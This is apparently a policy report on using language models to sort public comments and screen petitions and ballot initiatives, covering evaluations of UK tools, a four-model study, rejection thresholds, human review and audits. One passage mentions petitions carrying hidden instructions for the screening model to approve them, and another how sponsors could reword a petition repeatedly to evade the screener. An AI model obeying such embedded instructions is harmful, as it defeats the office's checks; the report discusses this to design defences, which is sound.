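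No court appears to have ruled on whether an agency may use AI to sort or answer comments. The closest decision concerns humanities grants. In 2025, DOGE staff asked ChatGPT to say, in fewer than 120 characters, whether individual grants involved diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). According to Bloomberg (2026), an employee said he had not defined "DEI" in the prompts and didn't know how ChatGPT interpreted it. The answers went into a spreadsheet alongside staff recommendations, and the government ended more than 1,400 grants.

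On 7 May 2026, Judge Colleen McMahon ruled the grant terminations unconstitutional. *Judge Blasts Use of ChatGPT in Federal Grant Purge* (2026), published by the conservative outlet RedState, reports that she also found that DOGE had no legal authority to direct the terminations, that the process was arbitrary and opaque, and that it involved improper AI-assisted classifications. RedState expected an appeal.

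The ruling doesn't make AI sorting unlawful. The government used the labels to take money from people on constitutionally suspect grounds, and would have been in legal trouble even if clerks had applied them by hand. Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, speaking on the same panel as Coglianese, warned that officials could just as easily tell a model to ignore every comment that mentions race or gender. That would be deliberate abuse, and fairly easy to condemn if the instruction became public. An agency could also repeat the mistake of leaving a key term undefined, in good faith, by asking a model which comments are "substantive" without telling it what the word means.

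## How accurately do models sort public comments?

Language models can usually identify whether a public comment supports or opposes a proposal. In a recent US study, four models were right 93 to 96% of the time. They agree much less with people, and with each other, about a comment's main argument. An agency that must answer significant objections also needs to find even a single comment that shows a rule won't work, but hardly anyone has tested whether models can do this.

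Much of the evidence comes from UK consultations, which are roughly equivalent to notice-and-comment in the US. A department publishes a proposal with a list of questions, and anyone can answer. The government runs 500 or more a year, and some get over 100,000 responses.

### How Consult works

The Incubator for AI, a team of engineers inside the UK government, built a tool called Consult to sort these responses. *Consult*, a technical record from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), describes the tool as a chain of separate requests to a language model, which at the time was OpenAI's GPT-4o.

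For each consultation question, the model labels every response as agreeing or disagreeing with the proposal. It then reads the responses in batches and suggests themes for each batch. In a consultation on advertising unhealthy food, the themes might include "freedom of choice" and "making healthy food cheaper". The model merges similar themes into one list and rewrites them in neutral language. Officials check the list and can add, drop, split or reword themes. Finally, the model assigns each response any themes that fit.

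Checking the themes takes officials real work. The Scottish Government was the first to use Consult on a live consultation, about regulating cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers. *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) reports that officials split one theme covering all "protected characteristics", such as age and disability, into a separate theme for each. They liked the final list but found each round of changes as hard as the one before.

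Sorting the responses is then very cheap. DSIT's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports that Consult processed more than 50,000 responses to the Independent Water Commission, a review of the water sector, in about two hours for £240. That is about half a penny per response. Experts spent another 22 hours checking the results, enough time to check about 3,400 responses at the 23 seconds each that Scottish reviewers typically took. The team also read stakeholders' responses in detail.

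Processing responses entirely by hand costs up to £100,000 per consultation, according to the Incubator for AI's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*. DSIT estimates that officials spend 75,000 days a year on this work, at a cost of £20 million. The AI tool Consult is still in limited use, but departments can join a waiting list ahead of a full rollout planned for 2027, according to the July 2026 government notice *Consult*.

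### Measuring agreement with F1

Evaluators usually report a model's accuracy as an F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the model's labels that are correct, and recall is the share of the correct labels that the model assigned.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose a reviewer labels the nurse's comment on hospital staffing with three themes: "patient safety", "workload" and "night shifts". The model labels it with "patient safety" and "workload". Both labels are right, so precision is 1, but the model found only two of the three themes, so recall is 0.67. The F1 score is 2 × 1 × 0.67 ÷ 1.67, or 0.8.

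Evaluators calculate the score for each comment and average the results, so a score of 0.8 doesn't mean that the model labelled 80% of comments correctly. A label counts as correct if it matches the reviewer's choice, and another reviewer might have chosen differently.

### How well Consult did

The table shows the main published scores for Consult and for a separate tool built by the Department for Transport. The third column gives the score when evaluators compared two people, or two groups of people, in the same way.

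| Test | Tool compared with people | People compared with each other | Did reviewers see the tool's labels first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consult, Scottish Government | 0.76 | Not measured | Yes |
| Consult, water review | 0.79 and 0.82 | 0.74 | Not given in the press release |
| Consult, disability benefits | 0.82 | 0.71 | Yes |
| Transport tool, blind test | 0.75 | No F1 score reported | No |
| Transport tool, live use | 0.93 | No F1 score reported | Yes |

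The water review has two scores because DSIT compared Consult with two groups of reviewers. Consult's sorting matched each group's more closely than the groups' matched each other, which suggests that it sorted responses about as consistently as another team of experts would have.

DSIT also reports that Consult agreed with at least one of the two groups 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time. This comparison favors Consult, because Consult could match either group, while each group could match only the other. A third group of people no better than the first two could also have scored well above 55%. If it had agreed with each of them on 55% of responses, and all three had agreed on 30%, it would have matched at least one of them on 80% (55 + 55 − 30).

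The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) reports the largest test, in which 125 people reviewed the themes that the AI tool Consult had assigned to 87,738 responses to a consultation on reforming disability benefits. Reviewers left the themes unchanged for 73% of responses, whereas two reviewers who checked the same response ended up with identical themes 65% of the time.

This test also favored Consult, because reviewers saw its themes already ticked and changed the ones they disagreed with, typically in 19 seconds. If two reviewers each changed a different, random fifth of the responses, each would agree with Consult on 80% of them, but they would agree with each other on only about 60%. Consult would then seem to do better than people simply because both reviewers started from its answers. The test's own two figures also came from different phases, and officials gave further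 feedback on the themes in between.

In the same evaluation, Consult's scores on responses that people sent through a campaign website jumped between phases. When two reviewers checked each response, Consult scored 0.46 against one and 0.42 against the other, and the reviewers scored about 0.48 against each other. In the next phase, with one reviewer per response, Consult scored 0.86. The Incubator for AI calls these findings encouraging but doesn't explain the jump. Until someone does, neither phase's scores are a good guide to how Consult handles campaign responses.

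An earlier test avoided some of these problems by having a senior adviser decide the right answer for each response. Consult matched the adviser about 95% of the time on whether a response answered the question and about 85% on whether it agreed with the proposal. On themes it matched 62% of the time, compared with 70 to 73% for two other advisers. The human advisers made clerical mistakes, such as skipping a response or misplacing a label, in about 2.5% of cases, more often than Consult did. They also took six hours to do work that Consult did in three minutes.

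### The Department for Transport's tool

The Department for Transport developed its own tool with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. In April, Horton (2026) reported in *DfT turns to AI to tackle consultation data overload* that the department had rolled it out.

The tool works much like Consult but uses several runs of Google's Gemini models. To find themes, each run reads the responses in a different random order. When the tool sorts the responses, it assigns a theme only if most runs agree. It also searches for "golden insights", points that only a few people make but that could matter a great deal for policy.

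The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) includes a blind test, in which people sorted about 9,100 responses without seeing the tool's work. The tool found 124 (75%) of the 165 themes that people had found. When the evaluators gave it the people's themes to assign, it scored 0.75.

Those figures rose to 90% and 0.93 on live consultations, where reviewers started from the tool's answers. Part of the improvement may have come from better models and easier questions. But the department acknowledges that reviewers who see an answer first tend to stick to it, so the figures from blind review are a better guide to how the tool would perform unsupervised.

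In the blind test, only half of the tool's themes matched one on the people's lists. The rest could have been inventions, minor points or good arguments that people had missed. The evaluators couldn't tell which, because another model had done the matching.

The department also found that the tool generally agreed with people at least as much as people agreed with each other. The main exception was a question that two of the department's own researchers had sorted. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, the researchers scored 0.77 with each other and 0.60 with the tool. That result rests on only 50 responses. But most of the other comparisons used paid online workers, who agreed with each other much less, so the tool had a lower standard to meet.

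Errors can also build up when no official checks the themes before the model assigns them. The department cites a 2024 study by Francis and colleagues in which models had to find and assign themes on their own. The best model scored only 0.45 when compared with people's work, because a model can't assign a theme it failed to find. Newer models would probably do better, but they still couldn't assign any themes they missed.

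The developers had hoped to use the model's confidence to warn officials about doubtful labels, but its confidence was almost total for every label they tested, including the wrong ones. An office that sent only low-confidence comments to a person would have sent hardly any. Disagreement between separate runs of the tool might be a better warning sign, and the department suggests trying it.

The tool saves an estimated 50 to 70% of the cost of a medium-sized consultation, or £1.5 million to £4 million a year across the department. It also reads every response, whereas officials working by hand on very large consultations sometimes read only a sample.

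### How a good score can hide a lost argument

Suppose 1,000 people comment on the nurse-staffing rule. All of them support higher staffing, and ten also point out that the formula leaves out night shifts. Model A labels every comment only "support", omitting the point about night shifts. Model B labels those ten comments correctly but adds an incorrect theme to 300 of the others.

| | Model A | Model B |
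|---|---|---|
| Night-shift comments found | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Other comments with a wrong extra theme | 0 of 990 | 300 of 990 |
| Average F1 | 0.997 | 0.90 |

Model A's overall score drops very little because it still gets 0.67 on each of the ten comments for identifying "support" correctly, and it scores perfectly on the other 990. The agency would be much better off with Model B, whose mistakes only waste some staff time.

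If each theme were scored separately, Model A would get zero for night shifts, which would reveal its failure. But this works only if "night shifts" is on the list of themes. Otherwise, a model can assign every listed theme perfectly and still miss the argument about night shifts.

This happened to some extent in Scotland. Consult and the reviewers could both choose "Other" for a reason that wasn't on the list, but Consult chose it 47 times and the reviewers 793 times. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added "Other", they also removed the label "No reason given", which Consult had wrongly applied to people who gave an unlisted reason. A busy official would be unlikely to read a comment labelled "No reason given".

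Reviewers had sometimes chosen "Other" by mistake or to mark a negative response, so the 793 cases include some false alarms. When the reviewers looked again, they also thought that most of the missing points had been on a longer list of themes that Consult produced early on, and were lost when Consult and the officials shortened it.

In the disability benefits test, reviewers could choose "None of the above", but Consult could not. Reviewers chose it for 4.5% of responses in the main phase, or about 3,200. The Incubator for AI took this as reassurance that the list had missed no common theme. That is a fair conclusion, but thousands of responses still contained something the list left out.

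The evaluators also compared how Consult and the reviewers ranked the themes by popularity, and found that a theme's rank differed by only half a place on average. However, they left out any theme that fewer than 5% of responses mentioned. On a question with 5,000 responses, a theme that appeared in 249 of them would not have counted. This cutoff is reasonable for finding common views, but not for finding significant objections.

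The Department for Transport's human check has a similar gap. Officials read a random sample of responses to see whether the tool missed any main themes. In the department's example, 120 responses out of 5,000 are enough, assuming each theme appears in at least 5% of responses. A point made by one person in a thousand has an 11% chance of appearing in that sample.

The manual process has the same weakness, because the department's guidance recommends building the list of themes from 100 to 200 responses. Even in a sample of 200, the same rare point would have only an 18% chance of appearing. A tool that processes every response should therefore find more rare arguments than the manual process, provided nobody removes them afterwards.

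### Four models and 1,260 comments

*When Models Disagree* (Najera, Moon and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a summary of public comments depends on which model produces it. The researchers gave Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Medium 1,260 comments on a 2016 US proposal to require shops that accept food benefits to stock a wider range of staple foods.

In the open-coding part of the study, each model labelled a comment as supporting or opposing the rule and described its main argument in one or two words. The researchers repeated this with five versions of the instructions. They then gave the models a list of 17 arguments that nutrition researchers had drawn up for an earlier study of the same comments, and ran each model ten times.

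The models labelled support or opposition correctly 93 to 96% of the time, averaged over the five versions and measured against 150 comments that the researchers had labelled themselves. With only 150 comments, the differences between the models are too small to show reliably which is more accurate. With the expert list, accuracy was 91 to 93%.

The table shows how often the four models agreed on all 1,260 comments.

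| Result | Open coding | Expert list |
|---|---|---|
| All four chose the same theme | 1.4% | 29.9% |
| They split between two themes | 13.9% | 49.0% |
| They chose three or four themes | 78.3% | 12.4% |
| They disagreed on support or opposition | 6.3% | 8.7% |

The models understood the comments more similarly than the 1.4% figure suggests. In one case the researchers classed as deep disagreement, the models' labels for a single comment included "Reduced Access", "Access Loss", "Access Concerns" and "Food Access". Most readers would see little difference between these. Because each label was only one or two words long, the models were bound to express the same idea differently.

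The 29.9% figure is more worrying because the models were choosing from a fixed list. Gemini's theme matched the human label 70% of the time, GPT-5.4's 63%, Llama's 55% and Mistral's 41%. Mistral scored best on support and opposition in open coding, so an agency that chose its model on that test alone would have picked the one that did worst on themes.

Some of these errors may be reasonable choices. The list has separate entries for "Nutrition", "Health" and the relationship between nutrition and health, but the models could pick only one theme per comment. A dietitian might write about all three without indicating which she considered most important. Consult avoids this problem by assigning as many themes as fit.

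Najera and colleagues argue that the expert list suppressed disagreement without resolving it. They are partly right, because a comment about both cost and spoilage still makes both points when a model picks only one. But the list also removed many differences that were only in wording, which is an improvement.

The choice of model affected the themes more than the wording of the instructions did. In open coding, GPT-5.4 and Gemini produced more than 230 themes on average, while Llama produced 162 and Mistral 137. If an agency changed supplier halfway through a large docket, officials might mistake a difference in how the software grouped arguments for a change in what the public was arguing.

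The researchers also asked one person to label 40 of the comments and then reconsider after seeing the models' labels. The person changed 21 labels. Twelve of the new labels matched an idea from the models' first attempts, and the other nine matched neither the models' ideas nor the person's first label. The person initially labeled one comment as being about poorer people's health, then widened the label to everyone's health after seeing a quotation a model had picked out. This suggests that model labels can prompt a reader to think again, but it doesn't show that the new labels were better, and another person might have reacted differently.

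Besides relying on a single annotator, the study covers only one rule. More than a third of the comments were near-copies of nine campaign letters, so the models' handling of those few letters had a large effect on the percentages. The researchers had to label their own set of 150 comments because the earlier study didn't identify which comments its experts had used. Newer models might choose from the list more accurately, but when a comment makes three arguments, they couldn't settle which is the main one.

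### Minority groups and unusual arguments

A tool could work well on average and still do worse for some groups, such as people who write in a second language. The Incubator for AI checked Consult's results for disabled people and found an F1 score of 0.819 for their responses, compared with 0.815 for those of people without a disability. Reviewers used "None of the above" for 4.4% of responses from each group.

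These results are encouraging, but the margins of error suggest that disabled people sent roughly five times as many responses to this consultation as people without a disability, so their concerns would have dominated the list of themes. A better test would be a consultation on something like parking, where disabled people would be a minority of respondents and their concerns could easily be missed.

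The Department for Transport tested its tool on responses from about 1,200 people and found no meaningful difference by age, disability, education, ethnicity, gender or first language. The department recruited them through a website for paid research, so they were probably more comfortable with computers and written English than the general public. Only seven had no formal qualifications, and only eleven were 70 or older.

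The test also covered only how the tool assigned themes, not how it created them, and a group's concerns can disappear at that earlier stage. The department cites a 2025 study by Ashwin and colleagues, who found that models' errors in sorting interviews depended partly on who was speaking, but with no consistent pattern in which groups fared worse.

None of this measures what happens to unusual arguments. The closest evidence is the department's figures on golden insights. Officials' final lists included 749 of these rare points, and the tool had found 90% of them. But officials made those lists by editing the tool's suggestions after reading a sample of responses. A rare point that the tool missed would probably not have been in the sample either, so nobody would have counted it as missing. The blind test could have provided better evidence, but it didn't separate rare themes from common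 ones.

### Which results can a screener use?

Models now label comments as supportive or opposed accurately enough to give officials a rough picture of a large docket. Errors matter more if someone treats the labels as a vote count. On 100,000 comments, an error rate of 5% means 5,000 wrong labels, which could reverse a close result. People who comment are not a representative sample of the public, so even an error-free count would be a poor measure of public opinion.

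Checking whether a response answers the question is similarly reliable. In the early test, Consult also called responses relevant more often than people did. Erring in that direction is safer for a screener, because officials can dismiss an irrelevant response in a few seconds but may never see a relevant one that the tool sets aside.

Sorting comments into themes has no single right answer, so better models won't bring the scores close to 1. Officials can still use the themes to see roughly which concerns are common. The Department for Transport advises staff to write phrases such as "a dominant view was" instead of giving exact percentages. Its tool gives a range for each percentage, but the developers calculate the range by resampling the tool's own labels, so it doesn't account for wrong labels.

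A theme is much less useful for deciding whether a comment needs an answer. One convenience store worker in the US study objected that shops would have to keep a set number of units of each product on display, so perishable food would spoil. Gemini labelled this "Inventory waste", which preserves the point. Llama and Mistral labelled it "small business impact". That is accurate, but it would group the comment with those from every shop owner who simply disliked the rule. An official who read only the summary would learn that small businesses were unhappy, but not that the display requirement might make them throw food away.

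No published score measures how often a model keeps a point like that. Officials can lose fewer such points by keeping the longer list of themes. At half a penny per response, they could also afford a second search for points the list left out.

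## How should a screener's task be specified?

Anyone setting up an AI screener has to decide what it checks, how certain a result must be, what it may do without human involvement, and who can change these rules. Published guidance offers little help in deciding when a public body may turn a proposal away, which is the hardest question.

*The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models in policymaking* (Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha, 2026) calls for a named person to answer for each decision that a model contributes to. The principles cover collecting, interpreting and synthesising information and drafting policy. They don't mention rejecting citizens' proposals, and they include no error limits or right of appeal.

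In *Guidelines for AI in Parliaments*, Fitsilis, von Lucke and De Vrieze (2024) recommend that parliaments agree a minimum accuracy before accepting an AI system, and consider that false positives and false negatives may do different amounts of harm. They knew of no parliament that had done this, and they give no method for weighing the two errors. None of their 40 guidelines is about rejecting petitions. Of the roughly 70 designs in the IPU's *Use cases for AI in parliaments* (2025), only Chile's admissibility assistant concerns whether a proposal may proceed, and it only advises on bills.

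### A closed list of grounds

An AI screener should work from a closed list of grounds for rejection and let a proposal go ahead if none applies. The UK Parliament's list ends with a catch-all for anything inappropriate to publish. Staff may use it sparingly, but a language model could write a plausible reason for rejecting almost any proposal under it, and nobody could check those rejections against a definition.

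Staff also use reasons that aren't on the list. In the 2019–2024 Parliament, they rejected a petition about getting people safely to Kabul airport because similar ones were open. Its creator then asked for a rule allowing similar but different petitions. According to UK Parliament's *Review the petition criteria to allow similar, but different, petitions to run*, staff rejected this request as "already happening", an unlisted reason, because people could already start such petitions.

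A closed list of grounds for rejection will miss some abuses, such as a petition with hidden instructions for the model to approve it. An official could hold a petition like that for a few days and ask whoever writes the rules to add a new ground.

A long list of grounds also increases false rejections. Suppose a model checks each of the UK's 22 grounds separately, and each check wrongly flags 1% of valid petitions. If the errors are independent, about 20% of valid petitions will fail at least one check (1 − 0.99²²). Real errors would overlap, so the figure would be lower, but removing grounds that staff rarely need is an easy way to prevent false rejections.

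Each ground for rejection also needs a single definition. UK Parliament's published standard for duplicates covers a petition that "calls for the same action" as an open one. Staff told the Kabul petitioner that they also reject a "substantially similar" request. Their usual notice, which appears in *Require legislation to prevent misuse of any future digital ID system*, refers to "a very similar issue". Petitions for and against digital ID cards are about the same issue. Staff know not to take the notice literally, but a model given it as an instruction might reject any second petition on a subject.

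### Form and merit

The screener should be able to apply every ground for rejection without deciding whether the proposal is a good idea. It can check whether a petition asks for an action and whether the body it addresses could take that action, since these are questions of form. Voters or legislators should decide whether the action would work, which is a question of merit. Utah's test of whether an initiative would raise enough money comes close to judging merit, because someone has to forecast what the measure would cost.

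An office can help keep the two apart by splitting the model's job. The model first lists what the petition asks for and from whom, then applies the grounds to that list without seeing the petitioner's arguments. It could still misstate an unusual request when making the list, so officials need to see the list next to the original text.

Purely formal tests can also be bad ones, as Arkansas's reading-level formula was.

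### The threshold for rejection

Let p be the probability that a proposal breaks the rules, R the cost of a false rejection and A the cost of a false admission. Rejecting the proposal has an expected cost of (1 − p) × R, and admitting it has an expected cost of p × A. Rejection is the cheaper choice when

p × A > (1 − p) × R

which rearranges to

p > R ÷ (R + A)

If a false rejection is nine times as bad as a false admission, the office should reject a proposal only when the probability that it breaks the rules is above 9 ÷ (9 + 1) = 0.9. At a probability of 0.85, rejecting has an expected loss of 0.15 × 9 = 1.35 and admitting has an expected loss of 0.85, so the office should admit the proposal even though it probably breaks the rules. At 0.95, the expected loss is 0.45 for rejecting and 0.95 for admitting, so the office should reject it.

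The threshold for rejection depends only on the ratio between the harms of wrongly rejecting and wrongly admitting a petition, which helps because nobody can measure the harm of a lost petition in absolute terms. The ratio should differ between grounds for rejection. If UK staff wrongly reject a petition as a duplicate, the petitioner can still sign the other one, but the sponsor of a wrongly rejected initiative may have to wait for the next election. Wrongly admitting a petition can also do serious harm. If publishing a defamatory petition is four times as bad as rejecting a harmless one, the threshold falls to a 0.2 probability that the petition is defamatory, and the office would reject petitions that were nearly 80% likely to be harmless.

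That result is absurd because the formula leaves out the option of asking a person. Suppose the ratio is again 9 to 1, with a false admission counted as a loss of 1, and that having an official read the proposal counts as a loss of 0.2 and always produces the right answer. Admitting without reading then has a lower expected loss only if p is below 0.2. Rejecting without reading has a lower expected loss only if (1 − p) × 9 is below 0.2, which means p must be above about 0.98. An official should read everything in between. Real officials make mistakes, which narrows that range, but automatic rejection is hard to justify when review takes little of an official's time.

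For each ground of rejection, the office should set in advance how heavily to weigh wrongful admissions against wrongful rejections, and it should use the same ratio whatever the petition's subject. Otherwise, someone who disliked petitions about prisons could give more weight to wrongly admitting them, and the model would reject more of them.

### Checking the model's confidence

The threshold rule requires a probability, but a model produces only a score. The Department for Transport's tool reported almost total confidence even in its wrong labels. With scores like that, nearly every proposal the model labelled inadmissible would score above a threshold of 0.9.

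The office should first run the model on proposals with known correct outcomes, group them by score and count how many in each group broke the rules. The figures below are invented.

| Model's score | Proposals tested | Broke the rules | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 to 1.00 | 1,000 | 930 | 93% |
| 0.90 to 0.95 | 400 | 320 | 80% |
| 0.80 to 0.90 | 300 | 190 | 63% |

Only the top group meets a threshold of 0.9, so this office should set its cut-off at a score of 0.95.

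Comparing the model's scores with past staff decisions shows only how well the scores predict what staff will do. If staff used to reject petitions about "a very similar issue" and the new definition is "the same action", their old decisions are the wrong standard for testing the model. Several people would have to judge a sample of old petitions again under the new definition, without seeing the model's scores.

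### The same accuracy with a different mix of proposals

If a model is right about 95% of admissible proposals and 95% of inadmissible ones, the share of its rejections that are wrong depends heavily on what fraction of the proposals are inadmissible.

| Share inadmissible | Correct rejections | False rejections | Share of rejections that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 7,125 | 125 | 1.7% |
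| 60% | 5,700 | 200 | 3.4% |
| 10% | 950 | 450 | 32% |

If 60% of submissions are inadmissible, 200 of 5,900 rejections are wrong, compared with 450 of 1,400 if 10% are inadmissible. The share in the top row is close to the rejection rate that UK Parliament reports. Under the 9 to 1 ratio, a label of "inadmissible" would be reliable enough to justify rejection in the first two rows but not in the third. An office therefore learns little from a supplier's accuracy figure about how far to trust the model's rejections, unless it knows what share of its own submissions is inadmissible.

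In every row, a petitioner who followed the rules has a one-in-20 chance of being wrongly rejected. The UK figure looks good mainly because so many petitions there should be rejected.

The problem is worst for rare grounds for rejection. If a ground applies to 1% of proposals, the same model would flag 95 of them correctly and 495 wrongly. The share of proposals that break the rules can also change within one office. If a drafting assistant helps people fix their petitions before submitting them, fewer will break the rules, and a larger share of rejections will be wrong even though the model is no worse. The office should then check the scores again.

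### What the model may do alone

It would be reasonable to let a model admit proposals, flag possible problems and suggest corrections, but to let only a named official reject proposals, because false rejections are harder to notice than false admissions. But if the model flags a problem such as defamation or breach of a court order, where publication itself does the damage, the proposal should be held until an official has read it.

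Petitions offices have enough staff time for this. Five minutes on each of the 13,739 petitions that UK staff rejected in the current Parliament up to 25 March 2026 would have taken about 1,145 hours, less than a year's work for one person. Initiative offices have far fewer proposals to read.

An agency with 100,000 comments can't have an official confirm every "not substantive" label. It could instead require an official to sign a list of the objections the agency has decided not to answer. The list would leave out any objection the model missed, but the official would have to look at each one it found.

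A signature doesn't prove that the official thought about the case, and people tend to defer to a label they have already seen. For a duplicate, the software could require the official to read both petitions and write down the request they share before showing the model's answer. The office should record who decided, as Fourie and colleagues recommend, though it could leave the name off the public notice to protect staff from abuse.

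Flagged petitions also need a deadline, or delay could turn a flag into a rejection. Repetition.me's *Require legislation to prevent misuse of any future digital ID system* (2025) shows that the petition's creator waited 94 days for a rejection. If no official has decided on a flagged petition within, say, 14 days, the office could open it unless it raises a legal risk.

Suggested corrections need the proposer's approval, because a small edit can change what a petition asks for. *Scrap the UK Digital Identity Programme in Its Entirety* (Repetition.me, 2026) states that pausing compulsory use is not enough. A model that changed the request to a pause would have replaced the petition's demand with one it explicitly calls inadequate.

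### Who may change the instructions

Fourie and colleagues want policymaking institutions to keep control of the model, the data and the infrastructure. That protects an office from its supplier, but an institution also contains people with opposing interests, such as an attorney general who wants to stop an initiative.

In the UK, the cross-party Petitions Committee could write the screener's instructions. For US ballot initiatives, legislatures are a worse choice because citizens often use initiatives to bypass them. A board with equal numbers from each main party would be safer, especially if changes to the instructions needed more than a bare majority. The office should publish each change with its date, author and reason before it takes effect, and apply it only to later submissions.

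The instructions also need to explain distinctions that staff make from experience. UK Parliament staff rejected the petition *Speaker (or Deputy) to mandate the Prime Minister answers questions during PMQs* (Prime Minister's Questions, held weekly in the House of Commons) because order in the Commons is the Speaker's personal responsibility. But they opened *Introduce standards for answers to PMQs to be enforced by the Speaker*. The difference may be that the House can change its own rules but doesn't direct the Speaker from day to day. A model given only the two decisions would have to guess the reason for the difference.

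For ballot initiatives, the office should keep the same model version, instructions, search program and cut-offs throughout an election cycle. Otherwise two sponsors could file the same text a month apart and get different results because a company had updated its model. Since even a fixed model's answers can vary between runs, the office could run each proposal several times and send any with mixed results to an official.

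Keeping the specification unchanged throughout a cycle also preserves its mistakes. One solution is to allow corrections during a cycle only if they make rejection harder, and to hold other changes until the next cycle. After a correction, the office would recheck every proposal it had already rejected and give the sponsors of any it reinstated extra time to collect signatures.

A supplier may withdraw a model before the election cycle ends. Fitsilis and colleagues point out that parliaments can install some models locally, which would let an office keep the version it chose. A petitions site has no election cycle, but it could change versions on fixed dates. If it screens for duplicates, it must also record which petitions were open on the day of each decision.

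### Publishing the instructions

The office should publish the full instructions, the cut-offs and the model version, and let people test their drafts on the same screener. If it kept these details secret, well-funded sponsors would still learn how the model behaves by filing many variants, but a first-time petitioner could not.

The main objection is that people will tailor their writing to the model. This is often harmless. A sponsor who removes an unrelated clause to satisfy a single-subject rule has done what the rule requires. It is a problem when a sponsor keeps the clause and rewords it until the model no longer flags it.

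Repeated attempts make the model easier to evade. If a duplicate has a 5% chance of getting past the model each time its author rewords it, and the attempts are independent, it has a 64% chance of getting through at least once in 20 tries. The office could limit the number of tests and give reasons without showing the exact score, since people could use the score to check whether each edit brought them closer to passing. Neither measure would stop someone who had a copy of the model, which is a disadvantage of choosing one that anyone can download.

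Officials should read a random sample of the proposals the model admits. The office should keep secret any test cases still in use and the signals it uses to detect fake identities. But it has little reason to hide a ground for rejection, because people can't follow a rule they haven't seen.

### A specification for duplicates

The following specification uses the 9 to 1 ratio and the reading cost of 0.2 from above. It would apply to UK petitions.

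| Item | Specification |
|---|---|
| Definition | A petition is a duplicate if it asks for the same action as a petition that is already open. |
| Question 1 | If the government or Parliament did everything the open petition asks, would the new petitioner have everything they asked for? |
| Question 2 | If it did everything the new petition asks, would the open petition's creator have everything they asked for? |
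| Result | Two yes answers make a duplicate. Any other result does not. |
| Disregard | Topic, tone, supporting arguments and the merit of the request |
| The model may | Pass a petition on this ground if the checked probability that it is a duplicate is below 0.2. It may also suggest removing a request that overlaps with an open petition. |
| A named official may | Reject a petition after reading both texts, if at least 90% sure that both answers are yes |
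| Notice to the petitioner | A link to the open petition and a sentence stating the request they share |
| Deadline | The petition passes on this ground if no official decides within 14 days. |

Question 2 protects narrower petitions. A ban on all AI would satisfy someone who wanted to ban it only in schools, but many people would sign a petition to ban AI in schools and not one to ban all AI. Petitions that only repeat an existing one would still fail. For example, UK Parliament staff said that *Petition to reverse their decision to follow through with digital IDs* had the same "core ask" as the petition against digital ID cards.

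The petition on misuse of digital ID, which waited 94 days, asked for laws against scoring people's behaviour, using a central bank's digital currency to control access to money, restricting travel or purchases on the basis of personal or carbon data, and requiring digital ID for essential services without new legislation. Staff called it a duplicate of the UK Parliament petition *Protect the Right to Live Without a Digital ID*, which asked for a guarantee that nobody would lose work, healthcare or other services for lacking a digital ID.

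Granting the open petition would leave behaviour scoring legal, so the answer to Question 1 is no. The answer to Question 2 is also no, because the rejected petition didn't ask for non-digital alternatives. The rejected petition is therefore not a duplicate under the specification, though the model could suggest dropping its fourth request, which overlaps with the open petition.

The open petition got 23,067 signatures. In its response, the government promised that digital ID would be voluntary but didn't address behaviour scoring or control of people's money.

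The case also shows that the specification needs a rule for choosing between two petitions that are waiting at the same time. The rejected petition's creator submitted it five days before Lock (2026) submitted *Protect the Right to Live Without a Digital ID*, and staff decided both on 2 January. Lock's petition may have gained its five supporters sooner. The rule could sensibly use the date each petition gained its fifth supporter.

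Staff opened a petition asking for standards for answers at Prime Minister's Questions and a power for the Speaker to request a follow-up. The UK Parliament's page recorded 435 signatures for it. Another petition, *Reform House of Commons procedures to ensure substantive answers during PMQs*, asked for a similar power, but also for an independent ombudsman and votes that could lead to sanctions against ministers. Staff rejected it as a duplicate.

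Here the answer to Question 1 is no and to Question 2 probably yes, so the specification would let the petition run. The staff's decision is easier to defend than in the digital ID case, because both petitions come from the same complaint, most people who signed one would probably sign the other, and splitting their support could keep both below 10,000 signatures. But someone who wants an ombudsman can't express that by signing the open petition.

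The specification also makes it easy to get a copycat petition through by adding a demand for an annual report. An exception for additions that only help carry out the same request would prevent this. But staff could then argue that an ombudsman is just a way of getting better answers, which would bring back the original disagreement, so it is probably better to accept some copycats.

There are other cases like these two. Staff also rejected the UK Parliament petition *Ensure UK Digital ID Remains Voluntary and Fully Transparent*, which asked for a public consultation and a free vote of Parliament as well as voluntary use. *Strengthen standards requiring direct answers to questions in Parliament* covered both Houses, but staff pointed its creator to the petition about Prime Minister's Questions.

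No published figure shows how common such cases are. If 55% of the 13,739 rejections were for duplicates, and one in ten of those supposed duplicates was really a different request, a screener following the specification would have opened about 750 more petitions than staff did, an increase of 17%. Most would probably have attracted few signatures, as most open petitions do.

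## How can a screener be audited?

In an audit, someone other than the people who run a screener tests its decisions. Rejections are the hardest decisions to audit, because a rejected petition never collects signatures or gets a debate, so nobody finds out how much support it would have had. An auditor can still check whether the petition met the rules by reading its text, if the office kept it.

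Without an audit, an office hears mostly about its false admissions. The earlier hypothetical batch of 1,000 petitions had 25 false rejections and 75 false admissions. If opponents expose 60 of the false admissions and two wrongly rejected petitioners complain, the office knows of 62 mistakes, nearly all of them false admissions. It will probably make the screener stricter, which causes more false rejections, most of which it won't hear about either. Retraining the model on known mistakes would also make it stricter, even if nobody decided that it should be.

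### Re-reading a random sample

In the simplest audit, people review a random sample of the proposals the screener rejected. The auditor hides the screener's decisions and mixes in some admitted proposals so that reviewers can't assume every proposal was rejected. Two people review each proposal separately, and a third settles any disagreement. At five minutes per review, 300 proposals would take the first two reviewers 50 hours in total.

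Suppose they find that six of the 300 rejections, or 2%, were wrong. The share of valid petitions turned away would be higher than 2%, because UK staff rejected 13,739 petitions in the current Parliament up to 25 March 2026 and opened only 4,530. If 2% of those rejections were wrong, staff turned away about 275 valid petitions, or nearly 6% of all the valid ones (275 of 4,805, assuming that everything they opened was valid). Because the sample contains only six errors, the true share could be anywhere from about 2% to 12%.

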